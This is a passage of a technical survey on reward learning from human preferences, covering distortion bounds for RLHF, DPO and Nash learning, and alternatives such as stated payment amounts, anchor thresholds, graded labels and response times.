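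Shirali and colleagues examined how often this could happen with real opinions by estimating different groups' rewards from their answers to 1,519 Pew survey questions. Changing the mix of compared answers could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer for 136. These figures depend on a model that turns survey answers into rewards. They also count every question where a change is possible, so a typical dataset may alter fewer.

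### The best guarantee and the method that attains it

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz and colleagues measure how much pooling can lower the average reward. They use distortion as before, but average the reward over people instead of prompts. They assume that everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same temperature T. The paper writes β for 1/T. We call it s, for the sharpness of people's choices, to avoid confusion with the KL penalty β, which is unrelated. If people 1% of the time choose a response with reward 0 over one with reward 1, s is log 99, or about 4.6.

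With one comparison per person and a large number of responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

This is close to s/2 when s is large. It equals 2.34 at s = 4.6 and 5.0 at s = 10.

The proof uses a population like the one in the mirror-image example. At s = 10, 4.8% of people have a reward of 1 for response A and 0 for everything else, while the other 95.2% have a reward of 0 for A and 0.01 for everything else. Every comparison then splits evenly in expectation, so the learner can't tell A from the other responses and will almost certainly choose one of those. A's average reward is 0.048, five times the 0.0095 of any other response. Small reward gaps shift choice frequencies more per unit of reward than large gaps do, so the majority's weak preference cancels the minority's strong one.

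Nash learning from human feedback attains this bound exactly. It fits no reward. Instead, it looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average across people, against every other policy within the KL budget. Such a policy always exists if it may choose at random; in the cycle above, with no KL limit, it gives each response a third of the time. The guarantee follows in two steps:

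1. For any two policies, the first one's win rate minus ½ is at most s · (¼ · its average reward − ℓ · the other's average reward), where ℓ = (σ(s) − ½)/s. The ¼ is the slope of the logistic function at zero, its steepest point, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and s.
2. Let the second policy be the best one within the budget. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against it, so the expression in brackets can't be negative. The best average reward is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's, and 1/(4ℓ) is the bound.

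RLHF does worse. Without a KL limit, it picks the Borda winner, so the ceiling given earlier applies, which is the square of this bound, or 5.5 at s = 4.6. For large s, its distortion can be at least about s, twice that of Nash learning. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in s. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis, so the same results apply to it. Here is a population at s = 10 that follows the recipe in Gölz and colleagues' proof:

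| Group | Share of people | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99.98% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

The reference policy gives A and B about half the time each and hardly ever gives C. A KL budget of log 2 lets the policy settle on A or B but not make C common. Nearly everyone prefers C to both A and B, but because of the minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does (0.0245% of the time against 0.0223%). If C is more than about 21,000 times as common in the comparisons as A or B, this small difference determines how the fitted reward ranks A and B. RLHF then chooses B, whose reward is a five-hundredth of A's. Nash learning compares the policies that the budget allows and chooses A, because A beats B 73% of the time.

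Such extreme numbers are unlikely in practice, and the example requires the compared responses to hardly resemble the policy's own. But RLHF is also sensitive to how the developer forms pairs. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit even at a fixed s, while the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

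Nash learning still follows the majority when there are only two responses, so it too would leave out the grant information.

### More than one answer from the same person

A developer who knows which answers came from the same person can recover some of the lost information. In the coin-toss population, someone who has just chosen A over B is more likely than average to belong to the minority, and will choose A over C 52.5% of the time. The corresponding figure is 50% for any three responses that don't include A. A method that looks for such patterns could therefore find A.

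Gölz and colleagues extend their lower bound to two or more comparisons per person for any method that rarely chooses a response that loses to every other by majority. This includes standard methods such as RLHF and Nash learning. Tilting the coin-toss example slightly against A makes A lose to every other response by majority, although it still has by far the highest average reward. With unlimited comparisons from each person, a learner could recover everyone's rewards separately, average them, and reach a distortion of 1.

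Shirali and colleagues propose a correction to DPO that needs only two answers per person. It uses how often people give the same verdict on a pair twice to estimate how much the reward gap between the two responses varies from person to person, then adjusts the predicted choice probability accordingly. In a simulation with three types of people, ordinary DPO favored a compromise, while the corrected version favored the responses with the highest average reward.

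The correction is only approximate. Two answers from each person can't separate the mirror-image populations above, where the gaps vary equally, but three can, because the same person picks B three times in a row 23.3% of the time in the first population and 19.1% in the second. This assumes that people answer afresh each time, and they may not if they remember the question.

If the developer can get a label from every type of person on every pair, keeping only the unanimous verdicts recovers the average reward gap exactly. Suppose there are two types, one preferring B by 4 and the other preferring A by 1. When their labels agree, the odds in favour of B are e^4 × e^(−1) = e^3. The logarithm of these odds, 3, is the sum of the two gaps, so the average gap is 1.5. Shirali and colleagues tried this with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. DPO's agreement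 with the average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7%, and a separate reward model's rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. But unanimity becomes rare as the number of types grows, and they prove that with more than three types, any DPO-like loss that finds the right policy must discard all the disagreements. Fitting one reward model per type and averaging the scores avoids discarding labels, but requires training and storing several models.

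### Richer representations expose more cycles

A reward model computes its score from features of the prompt and response, called a representation, so two responses with the same features get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that this affects which disagreements the model has to reconcile. They split the excess loss, meaning the loss above that of a model which knows every pooled choice frequency, into two parts:

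- The embedding loss measures the information that disappears when the representation treats different responses as the same.
- The agreement cost measures how far the remaining choice frequencies are from those of any single reward.

In one example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next two-thirds of the time. If the representation has one feature, shared by the first and third responses, the choice frequencies average out to 50%. A constant reward fits these averages perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is 0.057 per pair. Adding a second feature that separates all three responses reduces the embedding loss to zero, but the representation then preserves the cycle, which no reward can fit, and the agreement cost rises to 0.057.

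The total is the same in both cases. In general, adding features can't raise the lowest achievable total, because the final layer can give them zero weight, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer a small network. It shows that part of the loss will remain however large the network is, because no single score can describe a cycle.

Dong and colleagues measured the embedding loss and the agreement cost on simulated labelers and on three real datasets: joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human judgements of chatbot conversations. As the representation grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate size. Where the features were nested, as in the simulation, a rise in the total at larger sizes must come from something other than the cycles, such as incomplete fitting. For DPO, the researchers held the policy fixed and averaged its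 implied rewards within each group of indistinguishable responses, so the DPO total was not the lowest achievable.

They also simulated ten rounds of training in which the responses shifted towards those with high scores. The total excess loss rose over the rounds, which suggests that training doesn't reach the best balance on its own. None of these experiments measured how much the excess loss lowered a policy's average reward.

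### Whose average?

All of these results compare rewards across people, which the choices alone don't justify. If two people have the same amount at stake but the second chooses with half the temperature, the fit gives the second person rewards twice as large and therefore twice the weight in the average. Exact labelers reveal even less. In the college example, no student's choices show that the minority's loss is 20 times the majority's gain. Gölz and colleagues make rewards comparable by assuming that everyone's lie on the same scale from 0 to 1.

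Shirali and colleagues defend averaging people's rewards by arguing that other ways of combining them are less well defined. Suppose one person has rewards of 3 for A and 2 for B, and another has 0 for A and 2 for B. A developer who wants to help the worst-off person would choose B, because its lowest reward is 2 and A's is 0. Adding 5 to both of the second person's rewards changes none of their choices, but A's lowest reward is now 3 and B's is still 2, so the developer would choose A. The average favours B both times. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards always rank the options the same way after such shifts. The proof doesn't determine the weights, and they accept that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. They call this choice a social and political question, and acknowledge that in some cases people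 may not have a reward function at all.

Other researchers avoid the comparison between people. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate objective and looks for policies that can't become better for one group without becoming worse for another. Both answers in the college example meet that standard, so it doesn't decide between them. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) infers a hidden variable for each user and lets the reward depend on it. The chatbot could then mention grants to the students who need them. This requires some evidence about each user, and it doesn't help with decisions that must be the same for everyone. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and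 Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that two-way comparisons contain too little information to separate hidden groups, and that labelers should compare three responses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own reply is to fit a distribution of rewards to each response instead of a single number. In one version, every response gets a mean μ and a standard deviation d, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(d_A² + d_B²))

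where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large d flags a response that people value very differently.

They tested this on a dataset in which some labels say which response is more helpful and others which is less harmful. Because the prompts revealed which criterion each label used, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the other criterion. The responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in reward for the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone, but only 0.53 for the mixture. The method had thus detected the hidden criterion without any information about it.

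The distributions also allow cautious scoring, which judges an answer by the low end of its distribution instead of the mean. On prompts designed to extract harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. A version that fits probabilities for ten reward levels did so 32.1% of the time when it used the mean, but 13.4% when it used the lowest percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

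A fitted distribution still can't recover the average reward from anonymous answers, since the mirror-image populations would produce the same fit. The formula also treats the two rewards in a comparison as independent, although one person judges both. Cautious scoring can also harm a minority that depends on a divisive response. If the grant information is worth 20 to some students and −1 to the rest, while the alternative is worth 0 to everyone, scoring by the lowest percentile rejects the grant information.

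## Other kinds of feedback that supply the missing information

A labeler who thinks a partly working program is worth 1 and a fully working one 10 could report those numbers directly. The learner would then know the difference in value without relying on noisy choices or comparisons of gambles. Developers mostly ask for comparisons because people find it hard to give numbers consistently. Whitfill and Slocum list the usual worries as noise, differences in how labelers use the scale, and mental effort. Richer feedback can remove an error that would remain even with perfect labelers, but real labelers can make new kinds of mistakes when giving it.

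### Stated amounts of money

Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They fit the reward model to these amounts with a squared error:

loss = (r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) − amount)²

In the repair example, suppose a labeler would pay 1 to get from the broken program (A) to the partly working one (B), 9 to get from B to the fully working one (C), and 10 to get from A to C. Only rewards of (0, 1, 10), or those rewards shifted by a constant, give zero loss. If the true rewards were (0, 9, 10), the first two amounts would be 9 and 1. The fitted rewards are finite even when the labeler never makes a mistake, unlike those from a Bradley–Terry fit to error-free choices.

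Money also provides a common unit for all prompts, which comparisons within each prompt lack. Theorem 4.2 shows that if the data cover every pair of responses to every prompt, the policy with the highest average fitted reward is the best one available. The proof has three steps:

1. If the developer's preferences between models satisfy a few consistency conditions, the developer ranks models by the average of some reward.
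2. The amounts equal the gaps in this reward, so the fitted reward can differ from it only by a prompt-level shift b(x) and a choice of unit.
3. Neither difference changes how the reward ranks models.

The second step assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the labeler however much they have already spent. It also assumes that people state what they would really pay, although nobody in the study paid anything. Overstating every amount by the same factor would do no harm. To put labelers on a common scale, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. This can cause errors if labelers see different kinds of prompts, because it gives the amounts from someone who judged only medical answers the same spread as those from someone who judged only poems.

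Five labelers gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers and reported that each label took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. The amounts look sensible in the two examples shown. In the pair with an amount of 6.34, the rejected answer to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message. In the pair with an amount of 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative.

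To test whether the amounts contain information that choices lack, Whitfill and Slocum trained one policy on the amounts and another with ordinary DPO. On held-out pairs, the policy trained on amounts had 55.92% lower squared error in its implied reward gaps. Some of this difference may only reflect units, since DPO's loss doesn't put its gaps on the scale of the stated amounts. They also argue that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong because the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. This is weak evidence, because the model specifies the noise in each choice, not how gap sizes vary across pairs.

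The earlier test with models that differ on three prompts is more direct. The two methods disagreed in 48 of the 401 cases. The method that used amounts chose a model at least as good as the alternative in 44 of them, and DPO did so in 16. (The totals overlap because the labelers were indifferent in 12 cases.)

In a simulation, a reward model supplied the exact gap for each pair. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on the gaps reached a 50% higher average reward than one trained only on the winners, and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. This shows how useful gap sizes can be when they contain no errors. The gains were much smaller when the same procedure used the amounts from people:

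| Measure | DPO | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the better response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

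We would expect this pattern if the amounts directed training towards important prompts. But most of the differences are small, and the percentages for style are consistent with a set of only nine pairs. The 55% relative increase in wins on Arena-Hard is a gain of only 2.1 percentage points.

### When noisy numbers beat flawless comparisons

Random errors in stated amounts cancel out with enough data if they average to zero, whatever their distribution, because a squared-error fit converges to the average amount stated for each pair. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning in general, where even noisy observations of the reward lead to the best policy in the limit, but unlimited exact comparisons may not.

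With limited data, the better kind of feedback depends on how much the gaps vary. Suppose model A is better on one prompt and model B on two others, and each stated amount has a random error with a standard deviation of 20. The table shows how often the learner picks the worse model.

| Gap on A's prompt, and on each of B's | Counting exact wins | Amounts from 1 labeler | Amounts from 10 labelers | Amounts from 100 labelers |
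|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, and 0.2 each | always | 0.2% | almost never | almost never |
| 10, and 10 each | never | 39% | 18% | 0.2% |

In the first row, one careless labeler who gives numerical ratings is more useful than any number of perfect labelers who only compare. In the second row, the ratings add no information beyond the order, so their noise only does harm.

Collecting more labels doesn't remove systematic errors. Suppose people compress large values and state the square root of each gap. For rewards of (0, 1, 10), they would state the gaps of 1, 9 and 10 as 1, 3 and 3.16, and the fitted rewards would be (0, 0.72, 3.44). The learner would then attempt the rewrite only if its chance of success exceeded 21%, when the true threshold is 10%. That is still closer to the truth than the 50% threshold that results from fitting exact comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.

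### A few numerical ratings

Labelers may not need to assign a number to every option. In *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019) study elections in which every voter ranks m options and then answers a few questions about how much particular options are worth to them. The voters can represent people who disagree, or prompts that must share a capability. All values are nonnegative, and zero means an option is worthless.

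The simplest method is to ask each voter for the values of their top λ options, treat the rest as zero, and choose the option with the highest total. Its distortion is at most 1 + (m − 1)/λ. A better method uses the ranking to decide what to ask:

1. Ask for the value v* of the voter's favourite option.
2. Choose k cut-offs: v* divided by m^(1/(k+1)), by m^(2/(k+1)), and so on up to m^(k/(k+1)).
3. For each cut-off, find the last option in the ranking whose value reaches it. Because the values fall along the ranking, the learner can start in the middle and halve the remaining range with each question, so this takes about log₂ m questions.
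4. Give every option the value of the highest cut-off it reaches, or zero if it reaches none. The favourite keeps v*.
5. Add up these values over all voters and choose the option with the highest total.

With 16 options and three cut-offs, the divisors are 2, 4 and 8. If a voter's favourite is worth 10, the cut-offs are 5, 2.5 and 1.25. The method records an option worth 9 as 5, one worth 4 as 2.5, and one worth 0.5 as zero.

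The recorded values cause two kinds of loss. An option that reaches a cut-off has a recorded value that is too low by at most a factor of m^(1/(k+1)), so these errors add at most that much to the distortion. The options recorded as zero are each worth less than v*/m^(k/(k+1)) to the voter. If we group the voters by favourite, the v* values in each group add up to no more than the chosen option's total, since otherwise that group's favourite would have won. There are at most m groups, so the second loss is at most m/m^(k/(k+1)) = m^(1/(k+1)). The distortion is therefore at most 2m^(1/(k+1)).

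If k is about log₂ m, this bound stays below 4 however many options there are. The number of questions grows with log² m, since there are about log₂ m searches of about log₂ m questions each. For 1,024 options, the guarantees are:

| Questions per voter | Bound if the voter rates their top options | Bound if the learner searches for cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | – |
| 11 | 94 | 64 (one cut-off) |
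| 101 | 11.1 | 3.8 (ten cut-offs) |

The method saves questions only when there are many options. With 16 options and four cut-offs, it may need 17 questions, one more than rating every option directly. It also assumes each voter's full ranking is already known, and sorting 1,024 options takes nearly 8,800 comparisons per voter. If the answers are only within a constant factor of the truth, the distortion is still bounded by a constant, though a larger one.

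Ebadian and Shah show in *Every Bit Helps* that a fixed number λ of ratings per voter can reduce the distortion to the order of m^(1/λ), or less if there are fewer voters than options. This is the best possible rate when there are at least as many voters as options. The distortion then grows with the square root of m for two ratings per voter and with the cube root for three.

Voters can also answer questions about ratios, such as whether one option is at least three times as good as another. Amanatidis and colleagues show that on the order of log² m of these questions are again enough for constant distortion, if each voter's values add up to 1. But the learner has to choose the questions well. In *Voting with Intensive Preferences*, Kahng, Latifian and Shah have voters go down their ranking and mark each step where the next option is much worse. If the developer then picks a single winner,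 the distortion can still grow in proportion to m, even though the voter has judged all m − 1 steps. One reason is that small drops can accumulate without being marked. If a mark means that the value at least halves, ten unmarked steps could leave the value almost unchanged or reduce it nearly a thousandfold.

### Fixed reference levels

Labelers can also judge whether a single response meets a fixed standard. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses these judgments to repair the model from the previous section, in which each response's reward is normally distributed with mean r and standard deviation s.

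Their Proposition 1 shows that comparisons alone can't determine these numbers. The choice probabilities stay the same if you add a constant to every mean, or if you multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Suppose two responses have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. People prefer the first 67.3% of the time, and still would if all four numbers were ten times as large. If labelers only compare responses to the same prompt, the constant and multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt.

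The remedy uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, which might correspond to "acceptable" and "good". Each label records which thresholds a response exceeds. The probability of exceeding threshold k is

q_k = Φ((r − τ_k)/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Writing z_k for the value at which Φ equals q_k, we get r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂. These are two equations with two unknowns, and their solution is

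s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

With thresholds at −1 and 1, the labels recover the two responses above:

| Above −1 | Above 1 | Standard deviation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.7% | 50.0% | 1 | 1 |
| 69.1% | 30.9% | 2 | 0 |

One threshold would not be enough. If 69.1% of people put a response above −1, its mean could be 0 with a standard deviation of 2, or −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.

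If the thresholds mean the same thing on every prompt and to every labeler, they supply the missing zero points, a common unit and the average reward across people. But the formula depends on rewards being normally distributed across people. In the college example, suppose the grant information has a reward of 20 for a fifth of the students and −1 for the rest. With thresholds at 0 and 10, the same 20% of students put it above both, so z₁ = z₂ and the equations have no solution.

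Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets in which labelers often disagreed. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on MultiPref, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 71.7% for Bradley–Terry, 73.2% for the normal model without thresholds, and 78.4% to 82.1% for the versions with thresholds. On the PPE-P benchmark, one version with thresholds scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%. With HelpSteer3 as the training data, thresholds improved accuracy on both benchmarks.

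The researchers made the labels by dividing scores from an existing reward model, or from DeepSeek-V4 acting as a judge, into three levels. The accuracy gains may therefore come partly from information about good answers already in those models. Because no person applied these thresholds, the gains also don't show whether people can apply a fixed standard consistently.

### Graded labels

Llama 3's developers collected four degrees of preference, merged the top two and discarded the rest, according to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. The paper proposes turning each grade into a number Z between 0 and 1, for example 0.75 for "slightly better", and using it in the Bradley–Terry loss:

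loss = −Z · log σ(gap) − (1 − Z) · log σ(−gap)

Here the gap is the first response's fitted reward minus the second's. The method assumes that each pair's average grade equals the share of people who prefer the first response. To encourage labelers to grade this way, the guidelines would define "slightly better" to mean that 75% of people would prefer that response.

Suppose the true gap is 1, so 73.1% of people prefer the better response. With five grades, labelers can produce the right average by answering "slightly better" 92% of the time and "same" 8% of the time. These answers vary much less than answers of 0 and 1, so estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 11 graded labels instead of 509 binary ones.

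Proposition 4.3 shows that graded and plain labels have the same expected loss if both are correct on average. With unlimited data, grades therefore add nothing to what a Bradley–Terry labeler's choices reveal, but they reduce the number of labels the learner needs. In experiments with grades simulated by a 27-billion-parameter reward model, finer scales led to more accurate reward models, and including some tied pairs also helped. The simulated grades were correct on average by construction.

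Real labelers may not meet that condition, and the inferred reward gap also depends on the number assigned to a phrase such as "slightly better". A grade of 0.75 implies a gap of 1.10, while the 60% given as an example in the published summary of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* implies a gap of only 0.41. "Slightly better" can also describe a small improvement that everyone notices, such as a corrected spelling mistake. Under the guideline, the labeler should give that improvement a grade close to 1, so these grades measure importance no better than choice frequencies do.

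### Response times

People tend to choose faster when one option is clearly better. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a psychological model in which evidence builds up in small random steps, moving on average towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward gap. The person chooses when the evidence reaches +a or −a. When a = ½, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the average decision time is tanh(gap/2)/(2 · gap).

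| Reward gap | Better response chosen | Average decision time (arbitrary units) | Plain labels needed | Labels needed with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.231 | 509 | 433 |
| 9 | 99.99% | 0.056 | 810,000 | 1,800 |

The last two columns show how many labels it takes to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.1, using asymptotic formulas derived by Sawarni and colleagues. Response times add little information when the gap is small. When the gap is large, the choices are nearly always the same, but response times keep falling as it grows. The number of labels needed with response times therefore grows roughly in proportion to the gap, instead of exponentially as it does with choices alone.

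The calculation rests on a simple identity. If we count a choice of the first response as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, then

gap = a · (average choice)/(average decision time)

If this formula is used directly, any error in the estimated time carries over to the gap. Sawarni and colleagues therefore designed a loss in which small errors of this kind nearly cancel. In tests on synthetic data and an image-preference task, this loss outperformed learning from choices alone.

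Decision time is harder to measure for text because the recorded time includes reading. If reading adds 0.05 units that the learner fails to subtract, the identity gives a gap of 0.82 instead of 1, and 4.7 instead of 9. Sawarni and colleagues state that their loss is also less sensitive to small errors in this delay, but with long responses the delay could be much larger than the decision time.

Response times could also help when labelers disagree. In the earlier population, 20% of people prefer B to A by 4 and the other 80% prefer A to B by 0.49. B wins half the time, as it does in the mirror-image population, where A has the higher average reward. Under the model with a = ½, choices of B take 0.196 units on average and choices of A take 0.244. These times are reversed in the mirror-image population, so they show which side feels more strongly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous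 Preferences* (2026) develops this approach for labelers who each have their own reward. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that choices alone are not always enough for a model to adapt to a new type of person from a few examples, and that adding response times removes this limitation.

### Tests with real signals of strength

*ResponseRank* relies on a weaker assumption about signals such as response time. It sorts one labeler's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger gaps. Only the order of the times matters, so it makes no difference if one labeler is always twice as slow as another. For two comparisons with fitted gaps s₁ and s₂, of which the first was faster, the loss is the negative logarithm of

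e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) · e^(s₂)/(e^(s₂) + 1)

The loss is 0.72 if the gaps are 2 and 1, and 1.53 if they are 1 and 2. With a single comparison, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

In simulations where labelers worked at different speeds, this method matched the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy with 61% to 83% of the data. A method that used a fixed formula to link time to the reward gap did worse than Bradley–Terry because it didn't account for the differences in speed.

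Real data gave mixed results. MultiPref contains judgements from 227 people, with four labels per pair, and records response times, whether each preference was slight or clear, and how far the labelers agreed. The researchers used each signal in turn to train reward models and tested them on RewardBench 2:

- Agreement between labelers raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry model. The method matched that model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.
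- Stated strength raised the score by 0.6 points, which is within the range of chance (p = 0.41).
- Response times were not useful. The labelers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which probably obscured the time they spent deciding.

The weak result for stated strength supports the view that people are poor at reporting how much they prefer something, although the labelers had only two grades to choose from and the method could learn only from groups that contained both grades. Whitfill and Slocum's labelers could name any amount, and their answers did improve the choice between models.

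Agreement worked best, but it requires several labels on every pair, so using 30% fewer pairs does not reduce the total number of labels compared with a dataset that labels each pair once. Like choice frequencies, agreement may also reveal little about how much an improvement matters.
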